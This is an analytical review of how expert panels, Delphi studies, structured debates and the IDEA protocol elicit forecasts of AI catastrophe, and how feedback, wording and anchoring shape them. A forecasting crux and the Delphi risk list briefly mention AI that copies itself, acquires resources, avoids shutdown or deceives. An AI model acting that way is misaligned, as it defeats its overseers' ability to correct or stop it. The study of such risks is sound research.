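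Sceptical and concerned participants argued on an online forum and met a member of the other side for a video call every two weeks. On the calls, each person had to summarise the other's view. The researchers moderated about 35 of these hour-long conversations and stepped in on the forum when people became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

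| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so whether they moved up or down depends on which average is used. The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only about 8% in log-odds.

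Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but the debate may not have been the cause. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to pay attention to AI. Three of the six said they lowered their estimates because of how politicians and the public were responding. Only one credited a better understanding of the evidence, specifically how often other species had died out after humans arrived. There was no comparison group that followed the news without debating, so it isn't possible to tell how much the debate contributed.

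Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main problem. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each side's summary of the other was close to what the other side had written. Concerned participants knew, for instance, that sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted long theoretical arguments. (Rosenberg and colleagues admit that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than being able to list someone's arguments. Three of the concerned participants and one sceptic were dissatisfied with the other group.)

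The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if testers found this, and the concerned participants would worry less if they didn't. On average, the answer would shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

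That sounds disappointing, but probability theory limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. A person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold after learning the answer:

current estimate = P(yes) × estimate if yes + P(no) × estimate if no

Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks a crux has a 20% chance of resolving "yes". If "yes" would lower the estimate to 6.2%, consistency requires that "no" raise it to 29.7%. This constraint is tighter for sceptics. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that it will later reach 1%, because that possibility alone would justify an estimate above 0.1%.

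The participants agreed much more when they looked beyond 2100. Both sides thought that AI better than humans at almost all economically relevant mental work would probably exist by 2100, with median estimates of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned participants a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450.

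Rosenberg and colleagues trace this partly to beliefs that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans reached their continents. Both comparisons are reasonable, and exchanging forecasts won't settle which to use. The study has since appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

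### What both camps missed

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The two camps were about equally accurate on these, but both had underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results of three language model tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils.

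| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters had expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035, and the experts had expected it in 2030. Several AI systems had achieved a perfect score by July 2026, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

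The experts did better on these questions, but their advantage is easy to overstate. All four outcomes happened because AI improved faster than people expected, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Comparing the experts' average probability, 24.6%, with the other camp's, 9.7%, favours the experts by about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the probabilities for the four outcomes gives a ratio of about 65 to 1, but this wrongly treats the outcomes as independent.

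The experts may also have done better on AI partly because they expected faster change in general. They were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology, where progress was slower than forecast. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million.

Debate between experts and superforecasters did not remove an error that both groups shared. An expert who expects fast progress and a superforecaster who expects slow progress can argue for months without either suggesting that it will be faster than the expert expects. Combining forecasts did reduce the errors that participants did not share. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, although even the median did not clearly beat a simple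 extrapolation of existing trends.

The institute found no significant link between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks. This weakens the argument for trusting the low estimates of people with high reciprocal scores, because if those people were better forecasters in general, accurate participants should also have tended to give lower risk estimates.

### Why four months of argument changed so little

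In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot keep disagreeing once their probabilities are common knowledge between them. The camps kept disagreeing, so they must have started from different assumptions or been less than perfectly rational. Karger and colleagues emphasise the limits of people's rationality, particularly their habit of looking for evidence that confirms what they already believe.

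Different starting assumptions seem at least as important. In 2023, the sceptics and the concerned participants took part in moderated conversations and could state each other's arguments, but they still started from different assumptions about how the world changes. Someone who believes that multi-step theoretical arguments are usually wrong won't be persuaded by another one, however well they understand it.

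Pride may also have played a part. In the journal version of the paper, as quoted in *Deep Analysis*, Karger and colleagues write that people change their minds more easily in private and when they have not publicly committed to a position. They think it may have been a mistake not to keep participants anonymous throughout. This is plausible, but the tournament had no anonymous group for comparison. An organiser could test the idea by giving random pseudonyms to half the teams.

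Weak rewards alone are a less convincing explanation. The tournament gave people little reason to reconsider their long-run forecasts, but the 2023 project paid participants by the hour and asked them to understand each other rather than to win, and their forecasts moved hardly any more than those in the tournament.

The debate did not produce a false consensus between the camps, even though people saw each other's numbers, often with names attached. This counts in favour of open debate, since conformity is one of the main things organisers fear. It also roughly fits Asch's experiments, in which people conformed less when they had an ally, as everyone in a mixed team did.

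The camps' failure to persuade each other doesn't show that people within each camp judged independently. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has worried about AI for years, and many superforecasters know each other. Suppose that errors correlate at 0.5 within each camp and not at all between camps. By the formula for the effective number of judges, each camp would be equivalent to about two independent people, and all 169 participants together to about four.

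The 2023 project gives a hint that people do follow their own side. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would signal new evidence. That is a sensible reason to follow someone, but it still means that a few respected people could change the views of a whole group.

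The camps' medians also cannot show whether members of the same team converged. Imagine three teams of five superforecasters, each with first estimates of 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 2% and 10%. After discussion, everyone in the first team says 0.1%, everyone in the second 0.4% and everyone in the third 2%. The median of all fifteen is 0.4% before and after, so it would look as though nobody had influenced anyone, even though the members of each team now agreed completely and at least two of the three teams had settled on a wrong number. To detect this, an organiser would have to compare the spread of answers within each team, before and after discussion, with the spread between teams from the same camp.

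## The 2025 Delphi study of AI risks and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since the 2022 tournament, researchers have set up two larger panels in which AI experts can learn each other's views without having to argue about them. One was a classic Delphi study in late 2025, whose members saw histograms and anonymous comments between rounds. The other is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of roughly monthly surveys whose members answer alone but can read the published results of earlier surveys. Members of both panels answered questions about catastrophes, and the two panels' estimates differ widely. The difference could be mostly due to the questions rather than to what members saw of each other's views.

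### How the Delphi study worked

Alexander Saeri, Michael Noetel and colleagues ran the Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries and published it in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Participants needed two years' relevant experience or three substantial research contributions. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own, but experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For example, 34 experts rated environmental harm and 163 rated lack of transparency. Each risk therefore had its own panel of specialists, with overlap between panels, and Saeri's team acknowledges that specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject.

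For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no extra effort to reduce the risk, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", with sensible and cost-effective efforts by companies and governments.

In September 2025 the experts answered without seeing anyone else's ratings. In the October and November rounds they saw histograms of earlier answers, other members' anonymous comments and a summary of those comments, and could revise their own answers. The supplement's example of feedback on severity comes only from the third round, so experts may have had just one chance to revise their catastrophe estimates after seeing other people's.

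An AI system wrote the summaries, which gives feedback a new way to influence a panel. The summary on misaligned AI begins with the concerned experts' views, quotes a prediction about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and mentions the members who think AI has no real goals only near the end. Twelve comments appeared below it, although 125 members had claimed expertise in the subject. Busy experts may read the summary and skip the comments, which would make its order and emphasis matter a good deal. At least one member read it closely and wrote a long objection to the sentence about AI lacking goals.

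### What counted as a catastrophe

Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10% within five years. AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, had the highest average at 21.5%, and weapons and cyberattacks had 21%. Misaligned AI had about 17%. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

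These figures are less startling given how broadly the scale defines catastrophe. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, a global loss of privacy or the worldwide collapse of democracy. Experts gave one set of probabilities per risk, so each had to decide which kind of harm to think about.

The financial threshold is probably the easiest to reach. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 lost their jobs for a year, the damage would count as catastrophic even in a flourishing society. The scale also doesn't specify whether the losses have to come from a single disaster. Some comments mention a threshold of $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from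 AI* (2026). An expert who adds up five such years, expects fraud to grow and attributes much of it to AI could call a catastrophe almost certain, while one thinking of a single event on the scale of a war might say 1%.

Another expert asked which level to choose for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion. The scale had no level for that range because Saeri's team had raised the lower limit for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test. They raised it because some AI-related risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

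The five levels may have influenced the answers too. When people divide probability among categories, they tend to move towards equal shares, a tendency psychologists call partition dependence. With five levels, equal shares would put 20% on catastrophe. An expert who privately believed the chance was 1%, but moved a quarter of the way towards equal shares, would write down 5.75%. This may partly explain why the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed at 5% or more even for exposure to toxic content.

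Saeri's team also summarised the catastrophe estimates with means, which a few very high answers can pull well above the median. The team reports that experts differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes are.

The estimates for individual risks also can't be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But it might be little higher than 10% if the 18 risks were different descriptions of the same few disasters. Saeri's team didn't ask the experts for a joint probability and warns readers not to infer one.

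### Agreement, revision and dropout

The study had a formal rule for consensus, but applied it only to experts' five-point ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. Saeri's team counted a consensus when at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. (The supplement gives the second figure as 50%, so it isn't clear which the team used.) Of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The scale probably accounts for some of that difference, because it stops at five, so experts with strong and very strong views end up giving the same rating.

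The finding about 18 of the 24 risks therefore describes averages. The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, more boldly lists them as risks that "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. Readers could easily conclude that most of the experts put each of these risks at 10% or higher, which the averages don't establish.

The experts clearly did not reach consensus on another question, in which all of them could choose the three risks that concerned them most from the full list of 24. Only 26.8% chose the most popular risk, weapons and cyberattacks. If everyone had picked three at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk.

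The first step in checking for herding is to compare the same experts' answers in the first and last rounds. Saeri's team reports the final results but not how far the averages moved or whether the answers became less spread out. A panel could have finished at 21.5% after starting at 10%, starting at 30%, or not moving at all. The team has posted its data online, so other researchers may be able to work out which of these happened if the files include every round.

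The published confidence intervals don't show whether seeing other experts' answers made the estimates more accurate. For dangerous capabilities, the interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, which indicates how much the average might vary with a different selection of experts. If every member had moved halfway to the average after seeing the histogram, the interval would have become half as wide, but the average would have been no more accurate.

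The experts' comments show that some reacted to the feedback, but in different ways. One changed their scores for competition between AI developers after reading other members' comments and considering how cutting corners can lead to severe accidents. Another first called schools and universities minimally vulnerable to interacting AI systems, then agreed with the others that they were highly vulnerable. A third wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating", and a fourth raised several ratings after deciding that the rest of the panel was underplaying the problem. Saeri's team chose the published excerpts partly for clarity and variety, so they don't show which reaction was most common.

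Of the experts who took part, 214 completed all three rounds and 58 (21%) did not. That dropout rate is modest for a Delphi study, but the published breakdown of the panel by region, employer and gender doesn't separate those who left from those who stayed. Dropouts can shift the average even if nobody changes their mind. For example, if 120 experts put the risk from dangerous capabilities at 18% on average, and 25 of them, who averaged 4.7%, then dropped out, the average of the remaining 95 would be 21.5%.

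To save time, the questionnaire also filled in each expert's earlier answers. Experts could keep an old estimate with no effort, but had to redistribute the 100 points to change it. Meijering and Tobi found that people revised less when they could see their own earlier ratings, so filling in the answers probably reduced both herding and learning.

Even a full record of the revisions would leave their cause uncertain, because everyone in the later rounds received feedback. News could also have changed the experts' estimates. Two of the published comments mention Sora 2, a video generator that OpenAI released at the end of September, and an expert who became more worried about disinformation in October may have been reacting to Sora 2 rather than to the histogram.

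Everyone in this study gave a first estimate before seeing the panel's ratings, which many online surveys can't guarantee. In the Millennium Project's real-time Delphi on governing artificial general intelligence, for example, participants who signed in during mid-November 2023 would have found few comments, while those who signed in at the end of December could read six weeks' worth.

### What LEAP's members see of each other

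The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. The experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Experts receive about $167 per survey, and there are prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons.

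The institute chose most of the people it invited, so it can compare those who joined with those who didn't. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to the effective altruism movement, compared with 14% of those invited. Giving these experts less weight made no meaningful difference to the overall results of the first three surveys. However, those surveys didn't focus on catastrophe, where the weighting might matter more.

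Murphy and colleagues do not describe any feedback from other members while a survey is open. Once the results are published, members can compare their forecasts with everyone else's, and as questions resolve they will be able to compare their accuracy. LEAP therefore resembles a very slow Delphi in which most questions change from round to round. A member who answers one survey without seeing others' forecasts may have read the panel's views on a closely related question a few months before. Estimize could tell which users had looked at other people's forecasts, but LEAP's published methods do not mention a record of which members read the results.

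Members also see some of the same background figures, which can push all their answers in one direction even if they have no contact with each other. For a question about the share of American working hours that involve generative AI, the survey gave a starting figure of 2%. The economists who produced that figure later revised their work, and the midpoint of their new range was 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% by 2030, nine times the figure shown. Someone who reached 18% by multiplying the starting figure by nine would have forecast 37% if shown 4.1%. We don't know how many experts reason this way, but averaging more answers from those who do wouldn't correct the error.

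Some LEAP questions are about the panel itself. In one, experts estimate the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median estimate is 80%. Other members' views are part of what the experts are predicting, so reading earlier results is good research. But the panel can then influence the outcome it is forecasting, since members who read that their colleagues expect to agree by 2050 may find it easier to agree when the time comes.

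### A question LEAP asked twice

In its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, LEAP repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040. Members answered on the "Technological Richter Scale", on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute had published the first results in the meantime. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

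| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The experts also agreed more with each other, as the share who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. In a Delphi report, this convergence would look like the effect of feedback.

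But the experts raised their forecasts, moving away from the superforecasters' earlier ones. They would have lowered them if the two groups had only been moving towards each other. The simplest explanation is that AI had improved a lot in nine months. The superforecasters may have moved further because they had expected less progress and were more surprised, or because some of them deferred to the experts. LEAP can't separate these explanations, because every member could read both the published results and the news.

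Individual answers changed more than the averages suggest. About 15% of participants raised their estimate by more than a full level, and 11% lowered theirs by that much. A level is a big step, roughly the difference between credit cards and electricity. Some of those who lowered their estimates must have had reasons, but part of the movement probably comes from people answering a hard question twice. So even when a quarter of a Delphi panel makes large revisions, the feedback may not have caused them all.

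### LEAP's estimates of catastrophe

LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, defined catastrophe much more strictly than the Delphi study did, as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years (over 800 million people today). The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the probability that AI would cause this in two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median estimates were as follows.

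| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The overall risk depends on how likely each scenario is. In LEAP's first survey, the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for the middle scenario. If the risk in the middle scenario is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk by 2100 is between 3.8% and 7.8%. This range is rough because the calculation mixes averages with medians. The 2022 tournament used nearly the same definition of catastrophe, and its median estimates were 12% for AI experts and 2.1% for superforecasters.

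The panel's experts disagreed widely about how fast AI would progress. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

News of a breakthrough can therefore raise a panel's estimate of catastrophe risk without changing anyone's view of how dangerous advanced AI would be. Suppose such news led the experts to give rapid progress a 60% chance, the middle scenario 30% and slow progress 10%. If their risk estimates for each scenario stayed the same, the overall risk by 2100 would be between 6.8% and 9.2%. An organiser who had shown members each other's answers in the meantime might easily attribute the increase to the feedback.

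### Why the two panels don't measure the effect of feedback

The Delphi members saw each other's answers and gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answered alone and gave AI as a whole a chance of between 0.08% and 1%. The two studies differ in almost every respect, so this gap is weak evidence that Delphi panels lead their members to alarming conclusions.

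| | Delphi study | LEAP's ninth survey |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Deaths of more than 10% of people within five years |
| Horizon | Five years | 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| Scenarios | With and without extra mitigations | Slow and rapid AI progress |
| Experts | Specialists in the risk they rated | Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers |
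| Summary | Mean | Median |
| Others' answers | Shown between rounds | Published after earlier surveys |

LEAP's estimates depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. In the same survey, experts also estimated the chance of a far smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% by 2050, which is 12 to 62 times the estimates for the larger catastrophe by the same date. The Delphi study's highest figure is about 22 times LEAP's 2030 estimate under rapid progress and about 270 times its estimate under slow progress. A looser definition could therefore explain all of the gap under rapid progress and much of the gap under slow progress.

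The smaller event also allows a closer comparison. LEAP's experts thought that if it happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying this by 62% gives about 16%, which is still below the Delphi average for dangerous capabilities alone, even though 50 deaths is a much lower bar than a million. So the definition of catastrophe may not explain the whole difference. Some Delphi members were adding up years of fraud or thinking about harm to democracy, neither of which would count as a single event with 50 deaths. The Delphi panel also consisted of people who work on AI risks. Its figures are means, and in the survey of 1,321 AI researchers that Kauk used for comparison, the mean was three times the median.

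We can't separate the effect of feedback from the effects of all these other differences. Without the Delphi panel's first-round averages, we don't even know whether seeing other people's answers made its members more or less worried.

### When the wording moves the answer

How a question is asked can change estimates of extinction risk far more than feedback did in any of the experiments described so far. The clearest example comes from the public surveys that accompanied the 2022 tournament. When the organisers asked for a percentage, the typical answer for extinction by 2100 was a few per cent. When they asked for odds and gave the odds of some familiar rare events as examples, it was one in tens of millions, which is lower by a factor of several hundred thousand. The organisers changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so it's hard to tell which mattered more.

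Both versions can clearly influence the answer. People who have to type a percentage will usually think of whole numbers, and 1% feels like a way of saying "almost certainly not". People who have just read the odds of a freak accident may feel that extinction should be even less likely. The examples help explain what a tiny probability means, but they also encourage respondents to give one.

Experts' estimates seem to be steadier, although wording affects them too. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that surveys machine-learning researchers, randomly gave them different versions of its questions. The median was 5% among researchers asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. It was 10% among those asked for the chance that humans' inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. The second median should be no higher than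 the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

The same survey also asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they expected an even chance of this by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, they said 2116. This 69-year gap is hard to defend, because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks.

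Saeri's team kept its description of "pragmatic mitigations" short because it feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would anchor the experts. As a result, different experts may have imagined quite different policies. LEAP instead gives its experts detailed scenarios and background data, which risks everyone relying on the same figures.

A badly chosen answer format can produce false agreement even when panel members never see each other's answers. If thirty experts believe the risk is between 0.001% and 0.5%, but all round up to 1% because the form seems to require whole numbers, the organiser will see thirty identical estimates.

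## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to ask about AI catastrophe

People's answers usually become more alike when they see each other's, and what the panel gains from this depends on the format. The table gives the strength of the evidence in brackets. Strong evidence comes from large experiments that agree, moderate evidence from one good trial or several flawed ones, and weak evidence from indirect results or theory.

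| Format | Herding | Anchoring | False consensus | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic Delphi | Members move towards the median, partly because they learn from it (moderate) | Invented results also pull answers, but perhaps through herding (weak) | Agreement grows much more than accuracy (strong) | More accurate individuals and a slightly better median (moderate) |
| Real-time Delphi | Little after a blind first answer (moderate), probably more without one (weak) | A bad early median can stick (moderate) | About as much convergence as with rounds (moderate) | Faster, with fewer dropouts (moderate) |
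| Prediction market | People who trust the price don't trade against it (weak) | Wrong prices can last for months (strong), though perhaps for other reasons (weak) | A single price hides disagreement (weak) | Pays people to correct errors on questions that resolve soon (moderate) |
| Open deliberation | Little between opposing camps (moderate), unknown within them | Hardly tested on AI risk (weak) | Like-minded groups become more alike and more extreme (moderate) | Shows why people disagree (moderate) |

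None of this evidence comes from forecasts of AI catastrophe that could be scored for accuracy. An organiser therefore has to judge which experiments most resemble the planned panel, and knowing why their results differ helps.

### Why the experiments disagree

The worst results came from people who saw a consensus before forming a view. Online crowds that saw the running median did not recover from poor early answers, and students who saw earlier yes-or-no choices reached fewer correct majorities. In the COHESION trial, where everyone answered blind first, people later changed only about one rating in seven. But people can still follow the group after giving a blind estimate. Estimize users who revised their blind forecasts moved about halfway to the average, and for most stocks in the pilot the average became slightly less accurate. The main advantage of a blind estimate is that the organiser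 can still use it after people revise their answers.

Sharing reasons makes a difference when somebody knows something the others don't. The estimates of people in Buenos Aires improved a lot when they talked in groups of five, while Dalkey's students gained nothing from reading each other's explanations of their answers to trivia questions. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament read each other's reasons for months and barely changed their estimates, perhaps because they already knew most of the arguments.

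The COHESION team and the organisers of the 2025 Delphi study had no true answer to compare responses with, so they could measure agreement but not accuracy. Researchers who could check the answers usually found that agreement had grown much faster than accuracy.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether individual accuracy or the accuracy of the group's average matters more. Seeing other people's numbers made individual Zurich students and Estimize users more accurate, but it did little to improve the Zurich groups' averages and made Estimize's slightly less accurate. Individual accuracy matters more to a company that wants its staff to think more clearly about AI risk. A government that wants one probability needs an accurate panel estimate, so it has less reason to let panel members see each other's numbers.

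### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol combines blind estimates, discussion and private revision. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts study the question and answer privately, then see everyone's answers under codenames and discuss them with a facilitator. They answer again privately, and the organiser averages the second answers. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree.

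Experts give their lowest plausible probability, then their highest, and then their best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to anchor on it. For quantities such as the number of cyberattacks in a year, they also say how sure they are that the truth lies within their range. The organiser then adjusts the ranges to the same confidence level so that the experts can compare them. If someone's best guess is 100 and they are 60% sure of a range from 80 to 160, their 80% range becomes 73 to 180.

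Hemming and colleagues give an example of why discussion can be worthwhile despite its drawbacks. Experts estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish surveyors would count, on average, in a two-minute tow along part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one member of the group said 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer raised the mean to 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their answers and the mean fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. If the organisers had shown only the mean, a member who had said 0.2 and moved a tenth of the way towards it would have reached 1.2, more than eight times the true figure.

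*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a test on that question and twelve others about the reef. In one group, a member who had written 60 starfish told the others that this was a mistake and changed it to 0.6. A median alone would have hidden the error without correcting it. When individuals changed their best estimates, the median person improved 67% of the time. Changes in the groups' averages were improvements 52% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance, although six of the eight groups became slightly more accurate over all the questions. Pooling the estimates of all 58 people who finished was no better than using an average group of five to nine, as one would expect if many of their errors were shared.

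IDEA was also used in the American intelligence agencies' forecasting tournaments. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) report in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* that it performed well against a plain average and a prediction market. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues report in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that the correlation between participants' answers was effectively the same before and after discussion. This is encouraging, because the usual objection to discussion is that it makes people's errors more alike. But the protocol's own developers ran these tests, and AI experts who have argued with each other for years may behave differently from volunteers forecasting Turkish politics.

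### Two groups, two answers

In March 2025, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, published a small trial of IDEA on AI risk in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a language model's help. They described five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty and asked the experts, for each one, to assume it was the hardest the model could solve. The experts worked in two groups with identical materials. For each puzzle they had seven and a half minutes to answer alone, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

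Five of the experts in the published results answered every question. These are their estimates, in per cent, for the easiest and hardest puzzles.

| Puzzle | Group A, first | Group A, final | Group B, first | Group B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 30, 35, 27 | 28, 28, 28 | 25, 25.5 | 25.5, 25.5 |
| Hardest | 65, 70, 75 | 70, 70, 75 | 37, 38 | 38, 38 |

Group A had decided that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B had decided that isolated puzzles are poor evidence about real attacks, which are messier. An organiser who had run only Group A would have reported close agreement on about 72%, and one who had run only Group B, perfect agreement on 38%. The average of all five answers is 58%, which is far from every individual answer.

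The groups' private first estimates for the hardest puzzle were already far apart. By then they had discussed four other puzzles, and one member of Group B wrote beside a first estimate that the discussion had changed which features of a puzzle seemed important. A private answer is therefore not independent if the panel has already discussed a similar question. However, the organisers did not assign people to groups at random, so Group A's members may have been more worried to begin with.

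The experts also learned at the start that professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. They needed some baseline, since the study was about how much AI would add. But every final answer in Group B was within 13 percentage points of that figure, so it may have been an anchor too. Hemming and colleagues recommend holding back background figures until everyone has given a first estimate.

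In December, a larger study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of cyberattack and used IDEA for one of them, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Of the 43 experts approached, nine agreed to take part. Each expert privately estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, discussed the answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then revised them alone.

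The researchers checked whether experts who disagreed with the group were less sure of their answers. Some were, but others gave narrow ranges far from everyone else's. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group's mean and the width of their range averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8. The numbers alone don't show whether a confident outlier knows something the others don't or is overconfident.

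Experts don't accept every number they see. In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe sending a cybersecurity expert twelve estimates to review, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. The expert objected to all three. This is a much better result than in the Delphi experiments with false feedback, but it comes from one person whose job was to find faults, in a field with plenty of records of past attacks. A reviewer given a forecast of human extinction that had been changed from 2% to 20% would have much less to check it against.

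Researchers have also used IDEA on broader AI questions. In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, 33 participants proposed emerging issues in AI and human enhancement and scored them anonymously in both rounds.

### A procedure for AI catastrophe questions

A panel on AI catastrophe could follow IDEA with a few changes. All members should give first estimates for every question before anyone sees any results. The SaferAI trial shows what can happen when they don't. The questions need a precise definition of catastrophe and a date, and the form should accept answers such as 0.01% as easily as 10%. Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks for first answers and another week or two for late ones, after two weeks to four months of preparation.

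The organiser should then release the feedback to everybody at once, so that no member answers with more information than another. This means prompt members have to wait for slow ones, and some will lose interest. In the reef study, 76 people gave first estimates and 58 finished.

Members should read each other's reasons before they see the numbers. Someone who has just learned that the median is 2% may read an argument for 30% mainly to find its flaws. The organiser would have to remove the figures from the reasons and include arguments for both high and low answers, which would take a careful editor a few days. Showing reasons first is the least tested part of the procedure, since none of the experiments compared the two orders. But Hanea and colleagues report growing evidence that feedback must include reasons to improve judgements.

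Next, members see the numbers and discuss them in several separate groups of perhaps six to ten people, each with a mixture of views. If the groups reach different answers, the organiser learns that the discussion, or the mix of people, has affected the result. Codenames help people speak freely. The facilitator should ask what could make the true probability much higher or lower than the group thinks. Of all the steps, discussion takes the most time from people who are in short supply. In the reef study, it took place by email and lasted ten days.

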